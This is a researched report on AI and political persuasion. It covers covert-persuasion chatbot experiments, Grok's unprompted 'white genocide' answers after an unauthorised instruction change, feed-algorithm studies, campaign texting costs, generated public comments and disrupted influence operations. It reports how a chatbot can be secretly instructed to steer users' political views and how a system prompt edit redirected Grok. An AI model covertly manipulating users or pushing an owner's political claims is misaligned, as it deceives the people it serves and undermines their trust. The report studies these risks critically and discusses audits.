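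Political use is also concentrated around elections. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* estimates that primaries in eight states in May 2026 raised the share of political conversations there by about 20%, compared with 22 states that voted later. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations on Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the weeks before the 2024 presidential vote, election-related activity made up just over 1% of use across all of Anthropic's products, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, though a peak day and an average over weeks aren't strictly comparable.

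Limited exposure is therefore a much weaker barrier to persuasion in the last days of a campaign, when a short-lived change of mind is most useful to a persuader. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That may well be true of a presidential race. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know almost nothing about the options.

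A biased chatbot could matter a lot in contests like these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of voters in a judicial race ask a chatbot about it, and its answer moves one in ten of them from candidate A to candidate B. Then 1% of all votes would switch, moving the margin by two percentage points. The chatbot wouldn't need to raise the subject or argue at length. Velez and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to raise a subject.

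### What a shift of one percentage point would be worth

If a popular chatbot had 200 million users, one percentage point of them would be two million people. That figure overstates what the chatbot's owner would gain, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. An owner who wanted one side to win would gain only by changing the minds of that side's opponents.

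Suppose half of a country's voters use the chatbot, and half of those oppose the owner's preferred side. If 1% of these opponents switch, that is 0.25% of all voters, and the margin moves by half a percentage point. Most national elections would still have the same winner. But in 2000, 537 votes out of about six million in Florida decided the US presidency, and half a point there would have been about 30,000 votes.

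The estimate of one point is also very uncertain. Its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the same calculation could give anything from a slight backfire to a change in the margin of nearly two points. Reaching more people raises the number of votes at stake but doesn't make the estimate more certain. The change on the UBI index is firmer evidence that the covert arguments had an effect, since it passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had registered in advance. But the index also counts shifts that wouldn't change anyone's vote.

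Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Payment kept people using the chatbot, the news stories and suggested topics steered them towards the economy, and opinions on UBI were not firmly held. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. Only 0.3% of the platform's conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion, so a chatbot arguing about those issues would have had even fewer chances to persuade.

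Other features of the study may have led it to understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train the models to persuade or give them slanted sources. They also told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put some on their guard. The study ran for eight weeks, whereas people may keep one assistant for years. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the small effect lasted.

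A company with hundreds of millions of users could also try dozens of hidden instructions on different groups, measure effects far too small for an academic experiment to detect, and keep the most persuasive one. Asking users about politics to measure these effects might arouse suspicion, but the company could perhaps infer their views from what they wrote.

The main risk to the company might be lost business. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (0.13 SD), and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 SD). During the eight weeks, however, they used and trusted it about as much as everyone else did. They might not have left, especially if leaving meant giving up an assistant that had learned their habits.

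### A chatbot that raised the subject anyway

A chatbot's owner could get round the shortage of openings by having it raise a subject whether or not it is relevant. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, inserted the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on many unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

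SpaceDaily noted that Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide. But xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to an xAI statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The company now promised round-the-clock monitoring and published Grok's instructions.

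The episode shows that a single edit could change what Grok told people all over X without retraining the model, though it doesn't establish that an owner ordered a chatbot to spread a political claim. It also shows how quickly users notice when a chatbot ignores their questions. People who had asked about baseball had good reason to treat the claims as a malfunction, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of them changed their minds.

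More forceful persuasion may put users off even when it is relevant. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a second reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. A company faces a trade-off because the most persuasive arguments are also the easiest to notice and the least pleasant to read.

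Quiet persuasion is harder to catch, so the publicly known cases are probably the clumsy ones. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check the answers for political drift. Their covert chatbot mentioned UBI in about 11% of the conversations that offered an opening, so an auditor who asked it a few hundred questions about jobs and money would have noticed. An instruction that applied only to certain users, or only in the week of an election, would be harder to find.

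### Algorithms that choose what people see

Social media feeds can show users subjects they didn't ask about. A feed-ranking algorithm selects and orders posts for each person, largely by predicting which ones they will respond to. It is one of the "feeders" on Kokotajlo's list and the clearest example of narrow AI in politics, since it only helps decide which of other people's arguments a user will read.

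Researchers have tested these algorithms by switching them off. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to show some users the newest posts first for three months. This greatly changed how much political content people saw, and they spent less time on the platforms. Yet their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party didn't detectably change. Many readers took these results, published in 2023, as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

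*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without the platform's cooperation. Users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. This switched the algorithm off for some people, as in the Meta study, and on for others.

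| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023: switched off | X, 2023: switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 months | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Use of the platform | Fell | No clear change | Rose by 0.14 SD |
| Views on policy and current events | No detectable change | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Party loyalty and hostility | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

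The figure of 0.12 SD combines several questions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

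Gauthier and colleagues looked for the cause in the posts people saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who had the algorithm switched on also began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, which would explain why switching the algorithm off changes so little.

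If this explanation is right, the two studies don't conflict. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and the same change had no detectable political effect on X. Other experiments have found some political effects when people left Facebook altogether, losing both the accounts they followed and the algorithm's ranking. Leaving reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment and seemed to reduce support for Trump in one during the 2020 election, though the second result fell short of the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

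The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Nearly half of the posts in the X users' feeds were political, whereas Facebook executives used to say that politics made up about 6% of what their users saw, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. An algorithm that reorders a mostly non-political feed has fewer political posts to move up or down. Meta's algorithm might have had no political effect even on people new to it, but nobody can tell without an experiment that switches it on.

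Differences between users might also explain the pattern on X. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than other users, and they might simply react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that personality or other unmeasured differences could contribute. The group that had the algorithm switched on was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people including its controls. No participant had the algorithm switched on and later off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect from two different sets of people.

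Even so, the X experiment is better evidence about narrow AI than most chatbot studies. X's feed algorithm, which has no general ability, moved opinions more than three times as much as two general-purpose models did in eight weeks of covert argument, though the comparison is rough because the two indexes covered different questions. Feed ranking has an advantage at the step where the covert chatbot was weakest, because people who open X see whatever the algorithm has put at the top. Those posts come from other users, so they don't look like an attempt by the platform to persuade anyone.

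The algorithm may not have been designed to persuade anyone either. The posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which suggests that it selected for popularity and favoured conservative content as a side effect. An earlier study had found that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. A deliberate effort could have a larger effect. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, which the ordinary algorithm hadn't done.

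Seven weeks of the algorithm didn't change which party people identified with, so it may have won few votes directly. It could still affect policy by changing what a party's supporters care about. A Republican senator whose voters have become less supportive of Ukraine has a reason to vote against military aid, even if none of them has changed party. A platform's owner could also change the ranking at any time without announcing it. Because every user sees a different feed, outsiders would find such a change much harder to spot than Grok's remarks about South Africa.

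## What it costs to reach and persuade a voter

Most campaigns don't own a chatbot or social media feed that people already use, so they have to buy voters' attention. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated what a campaign would spend to change one person's mind with a chatbot, and compared that with the cost of video advertising.

### The price of one changed mind

The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of showing one person a message divided by the share of viewers it persuades. If it costs $2 to show somebody a message and one viewer in ten changes their mind, each persuaded voter costs $20.

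For advertising, Chen and colleagues started from their tuition experiment, in which a video of a teacher raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. They used the five-week figure and assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive outside the survey, because people at home watch advertisements less carefully than paid participants do. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one additional supporter for every 2,000 showings. Campaign professionals told them that a thousand showings had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each, so each additional supporter would cost about $100.

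The chatbot had the same 5-point effect after five weeks, and here they assumed that all of it would last. Recruiting someone through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39 per conversation, including the computing. Dividing $2.39 by 0.05 gives about $48. They also ran two advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. One invited people to talk to a chatbot and produced 55 conversations for $199.74 in advertising. The other offered $1 for taking part and produced 102 conversations for $264.35 in advertising and gift cards.

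| Method | Cost of one exposure | Share persuaded after five weeks | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |

The $53 figure includes everyone who typed at least one message. Only 73 of the 102 people typed a second one, and counting just those raises the cost to about $73. In all these figures, a "persuaded voter" is someone who has come to support a tuition policy, and getting that support may be easier than changing how someone votes.

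### Why the comparison is so uncertain

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on discounting the video's effect by 99% and not discounting the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues kept 1% of the video's effect because that was the lowest answer in their survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median answer was 14%. They chose the lowest because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and they acknowledge that they may have been too generous to the chatbot.

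At the median answer, an advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot would even if it lost none of its effect. If the chatbot also keeps only 14% of its effect, it costs about $340. It probably loses less than a video does, because someone who types replies is at least attentive. But to stay below $100 at Prolific prices, it would have to keep nearly half of the effect it had on paid participants, and nobody has measured whether it does.

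Chen and colleagues concluded that advertising was much easier to scale than conversation. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would persuade 5,500. Meta is much larger, but fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid offer there had a conversation of two or more messages. They estimated that showing the offer to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. This is more than the YouTube figure, so their conclusion depends on the Meta estimate being too high. That estimate may well be too high, because a university ran the Meta advertisements and people respond more readily to universities than to most other senders.

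Several inputs are out of date. The advertising price comes from 2024, and the chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August 2025, support for the tuition policy rose 20.3 points. If the same proportion of that effect lasted five weeks, the remaining effect would be nearly 8 points, and the Prolific cost would fall from $48 to about $31.

Cheaper computing would help much less, because nearly all of the money goes to finding somebody willing to talk. Computing accounted for about 5 cents of the $2.39, so making it free would save a campaign only $1 per persuaded voter.

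### Looking for listeners by text message

A growing number of American campaigns used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. These AI agents run on language models loaded with campaign-approved material, so their use is narrow even though the models can do more.

Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over when the voter replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that specialises in this kind of texting, said that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By the firm's own count, it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July.

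That is about one conversation per hundred texts, far below the reply rate. Many replies, including requests to stop, may have been too short to count as conversations, and the firm may have texted some people more than once.

Results were similar in the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000, or about 0.9%, had responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The text introduced the sender as a "virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Deseret News reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won by a large margin, so the conversations are unlikely to have decided the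 race.

People can still hold this many conversations. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports that the party held more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations, by phone and in person, during the previous year's election for the same court. That is about as many in one state as Vector Political held for all its clients in half a year.

Campaigns may buy these services for reasons besides persuasion. Convos, the company that supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, also tells campaigns which questions and frustrations voters raise most often. A candidate who learned that voters cared more about rents than crime could change every speech and advertisement, so that information might be worth more than the conversations.

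### What 25,000 conversations might achieve

Suppose a campaign holds 25,000 conversations, the middle of Vector Political's range, and they persuade people as well as the chatbot did in the tuition experiment. The chatbot's immediate effect was 13 percentage points, so 3,250 people would change their minds at first. The effect was 5 points five weeks later, so 1,250 would still hold the new view by then.

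If that took 2.5 million texts, the campaign gained one lasting supporter for every 2,000 texts, which happens to be the rate Chen and colleagues assumed for one showing of an advertisement. At an assumed 5 cents per text, each persuaded voter would again cost $100, excluding the cost of the AI.

Those 1,250 people would move the margin by 1,250 votes if they had all been undecided, or by 2,500 if they had all supported the opponent. The conservative Brian Hagedorn won a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court by 5,981 votes in 2019, and Donald Trump won the state by 29,397 in 2024. Even if all 25,000 conversations had been in Wisconsin, they would not have changed either result.

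The true effect is probably smaller. The tuition chatbot typically wrote 258 words over five turns to people who were being paid to talk to it. The head of Convos says the long political text message is dead, and his company recommends that its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Short texts remove the AI's main advantage over expert debaters, its ability to say more. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

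The people who reply may also be harder to persuade than survey participants, because some are already supporters and others want to argue. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the people they recruited on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. But undecided voters in a judicial race may know very little about the candidates, which would make them easier to persuade than people with a settled view on immigration.

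### What ordinary contact achieves

Experiments on real campaigns give good reason to expect small effects. In 2018 Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the cost model, and David Broockman combined evidence from 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, zero effect on which candidate people chose.

Contact seems to bring a few more people to the polls. Text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Vote Forward, a group that organises letters to voters, reports in *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* that one kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 points, while the effect of another, 0.1 points, was too small to interpret.

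These effects can still produce more votes than a chatbot does, because they apply to everyone who receives the message. If a campaign texted a reminder, which needs no AI, to 1.1 million of its own supporters and turnout rose by 0.25 points, it would gain 2,750 votes. If it instead held 10,000 chatbot conversations with a lasting effect of 5 points, it would persuade 500 people, adding at most 1,000 votes to its margin.

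However, texts may have become somewhat less effective since 2018. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One voter in Ohio described getting up to five messages a day.

### How people react to being approached by a machine

The cost per persuaded voter leaves out the people a campaign annoys. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each then read about a campaign that opposed their view on that issue and wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

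People judged the AI version less favourably on five of six measures, all on seven-point scales. They found it less acceptable, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future (by 0.38 and 0.50 points) and thought worse of the organisation behind it (by 0.55 and 0.48). They also saw the AI version as less beneficial and a greater threat to their freedom. On the sixth measure, they were as willing to take part with an AI as with a person.

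A campaign that switches to AI might therefore find as many listeners at first but fewer later. The damage could also reach people who never reply. If a campaign texts 1.1 million people and has 10,000 conversations that persuade 500 of them, one recipient in 2,200 turning against its candidate would cancel the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether that happens, because participants only read a description, and people can think less of an organisation without changing their vote.

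A chatbot might reach a few voters who would never open the door to a canvasser. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing than others to talk to an AI.

A campaign that hid its AI would avoid the penalty only until somebody found out, and hiding it is illegal in some places. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

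### Whether donations could pay for the next conversation

We can use the cost model to estimate r, the dollars raised per dollar spent, which has to stay above 1 for persuasion to pay for its own growth. Finding a listener and holding a conversation costs between $2.39 and $3.68, so a fundraising conversation has to bring in at least that much in money the person would not have given otherwise.

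In the donation experiment, AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, or about 28 cents at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. That puts r, the donations raised per dollar spent, between 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.12, a campaign that started with $1 million and reinvested its donations could spend about $1.14 million in total.

But nobody in that experiment could give more than £1. The fundraising company whose canvassers took part had raised an average of £36.50, or about $47, from each of its 22,583 donors to the same charity. If a chatbot's donors gave that much, the chatbot would need to turn 5% to 8% of its conversations into donations that people wouldn't have made anyway. That seems possible among a party's supporters but much less likely among strangers.

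Finding listeners by text makes it harder to break even. At 5 cents per text and one conversation per hundred texts, each conversation costs $5, so about 11% of conversations would have to produce a $47 donation to cover the texting. The pool of likely donors would also shrink with each round, because people who have just given are unlikely to give again soon. In the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a second request.

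If fundraising conversations only break even, the money they raise just pays for more fundraising and none is left to persuade voters. If a conversation costs $3.68 and raises $8.68, the campaign makes $5, so it needs ten such conversations to cover the $50 cost of persuading one voter. A party with a large list of willing donors could profit from this for a while, but such parties already raise money from their lists, so the gain from AI is only the extra profit it brings in.

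### What would change the estimate

The largest saving would come from no longer having to pay to find listeners. If people already talk to a personal agent every day and ask it about politics, the only remaining cost is computing. If each conversation cost 5 cents and had a lasting effect of 5 points, changing one mind would cost $1.

A campaign wouldn't necessarily get that price, because the company that runs the agent controls access to its users. If the company sold that access, a campaign used to paying $100 per persuaded voter would pay up to $5 per conversation, and most of the saving would go to the seller. The company could also use the access itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign could use the same persuasive AI, power might shift to the firms that supply it and decide what it will argue for.

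Using a chatbot every day doesn't guarantee a political conversation, as Velez and colleagues found with their covert chatbot. Chatbots could most plausibly reach voters cheaply when they ask about an election themselves.

Personal AI agents could also make voters more expensive to reach. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that Apple and other companies already offer features that can filter text solicitations out of the main inbox. An agent that read every message could discard campaign texts more accurately, and a campaign would have to persuade the agent to let its message through to the voter.

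AI might also reach voters by telephone. A Republican operative told Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that AI agents would soon phone voters to win them over. A spoken conversation might hold people's attention longer than texts do, but US regulators have restricted calls that use AI-generated voices.

The most useful missing number is the effect of a real texting campaign. A campaign could measure it cheaply by sending nothing to a random tenth of its list and comparing that group with the rest afterwards. It could check turnout in American states' records of who voted, and use a survey to ask about candidates. The comparison should include everyone on the list, because looking only at people who replied would miss anyone the texts had put off. If 1% of the people texted had a conversation, and those conversations raised support for a candidate by 5 points, the average difference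 between the groups would be only 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that would take millions of survey answers, so a campaign would do better to randomise an offer that many more people accept.

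## Observed attempts to sway elections and officials with generated text

A texting campaign has to persuade thousands of voters to change even a close election, but a regulatory board may have only a dozen members, and two or three of them can settle a rule that binds millions of people. Officials can't poll the public on every question, so they read letters and comments as a sign of what people want, and treat a large number of them as a sign that people care. A sender can exploit this without a good argument, as long as the official believes the letters come from real constituents.

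People were flooding officials with mass-produced comments before language models could help. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. An organised campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported net neutrality produced 7 million with an automated script. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* notes that the manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model can remove that clue by wording every comment differently.

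### Letters to American state legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would treat letters written by a machine like letters written by a person. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had it write similar ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five each, some written by the students and some by GPT-3.

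Legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 about two percentage points less often than to letters written by students. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they got fewer, but the gap was only about four points.

Kreps and Kriner reason that a busy office wouldn't answer a letter that was obviously robotic. That seems right, but a reply is weak evidence of influence. An office may send a polite standard answer to anyone who might be a voter, even if it doubts the letter is real. The experiment didn't track legislators' votes, and it lacked a comparison group that received no letters. It shows that generated letters can reach an office and pass as genuine, which are only the first steps toward affecting policy.

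Those steps took very little ability. GPT-3 was weak by later standards and made mistakes that no constituent would, such as a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Passing as a constituent is also easier than persuading a voter in conversation, because the letter writer never has to answer an objection. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but legislators have since learned that chatbots exist, so the same approach could work better or worse if the experiment were repeated.

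Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials could filter their mail with software, which researchers had found could recognise generated text with close to 90% accuracy. But if 100 of an office's 1,000 letters were fake and the software judged 90% of each kind correctly, it would flag 90 fake letters and 90 from real people. Many real people also use chatbots to help them write, so detecting generated text doesn't show whether anyone holds the opinion.

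Officials could instead pay less attention to mail and more to polls and town meetings. This would protect them from fake letters, but people who write sincere ones would also lose some influence, probably more than groups with lobbyists would.

### The campaign against clean-air rules in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about furnaces and water heaters. The rules set manufacturers a target of 90% electric heat pumps by 2036 and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

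Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. Klink didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

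Some of the comments looked odd, such as one thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments to check whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of comments sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

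No one has established that AI wrote the comments either, despite the title of the reprinted article. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. He had said earlier that the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, 20,000 comments would be a response rate of about 4%, which real people could have produced by approving a prepared message.

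The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but as a consultant he had an interest in saying that his campaign worked.

The board was also under pressure from many other sources. The day before the vote, Legal Planet's *These SoCal Clean Air Rules are Being Smeared* (2025) described a coordinated effort by SoCalGas and others to portray the rules as a ban on gas appliances. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about costs. Any of these pressures could have changed two votes. Board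 members may not know what decided their votes, and any who were fooled have little reason to admit it.

Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had never written. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they hadn't sent the comments submitted under their names against air-quality rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a Bay Area group that claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) reports a wave of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

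These attempts may not require AI. Anyone with a list of names and an email program can send an agency comments in other people's names, as the FCC found in 2017. A language model makes the comments harder to recognise as copies, which helps the sender only if officials check for copies but not for authorship. An agency that required each commenter to confirm by email would stop much of the abuse without having to detect AI.

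### Covert influence operations

Companies that run chatbots can see some attempts at political manipulation as they happen, because the people behind them use the chatbots to do the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates them on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform. Category Four covers operations that reach mainstream media, and the top categories require broad public attention or an effect on policy.

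| Who ran it | What Claude did | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, for unknown clients | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Built tools to target voters by constituency and manage about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of spread to real communities | Two |
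| Russian operative in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |

The French agency produced an enormous amount of text in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read it. Claude made the Russian operative more productive, but the operative reached far more people than the agency did because the radio station already had listeners. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station in 2017.

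An operation can also fake an audience. The Turkish company's platform let users choose how many artificial views a post should receive, and one request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them. Such numbers might impress a client, but they don't show how many voters saw the posts.

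OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same model generated the tweets at the same time, so the difference in views was probably due to the accounts.

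Even a tweet with 150,000 views may change very few votes. It would change 75 minds if every view came from a different voter in the same election and the tweet persuaded one viewer in 2,000, the rate Chen and colleagues assumed for a video advertisement.

The operation that OpenAI rated highest relied heavily on people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian operatives who had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operatives mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of the activity seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026)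 notes that OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five and had not previously disrupted one at that level.

The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents. In the reports, they took credit for getting false stories into the news. People reporting to their bosses tend to exaggerate, so these claims need outside confirmation. If the operatives did succeed, it was mostly because of the fake centre and its unwitting staff, rather than AI.

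At least one operation targeted officials. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to the government of the United Arab Emirates, which UN experts had criticised over the war in Sudan. The operation used Claude to help profile 18 members of the European Parliament, compile dossiers on the UN experts, and write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic says in its overview that such testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in the case study that it can't confirm the testimony reached its audience. It found no evidence that the operation had changed a policy.

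Most attempts fall far short of that. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills. The posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI put them in Category One. The accounts exploited a worry many Americans already had, so any later shift in opinion on data centres would be very hard to trace to them.

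### Romania's annulled election

People who think online manipulation can decide an election most often cite Romania. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents about the campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, just before the second round.

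According to the documents, a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. That wording is one reason the case appears in discussions of AI. But the published documents mainly describe coordination and payment. They don't show that a language model wrote the messages, and a simple script or people following instructions can make thousands of accounts post at once.

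Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed either. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicates the theory of a single foreign plot. Many voters were also angry with the established parties. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41% before losing the second. Much of the support for a candidate like Georgescu evidently existed without the TikTok network.

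If narrow AI mattered in Romania, it was most likely through TikTok's ranking algorithm. Coordinated accounts can make a video look popular, and the algorithm may then show it to people who follow none of them. This would provide the reach that the French agency's websites lacked, and it requires no skill at writing. The most certain political effect, however, was the court's cancellation of the election. Evidence of manipulation was enough for the court to act, whether or not the manipulation had decided the result.

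### Changing what chatbots say about candidates

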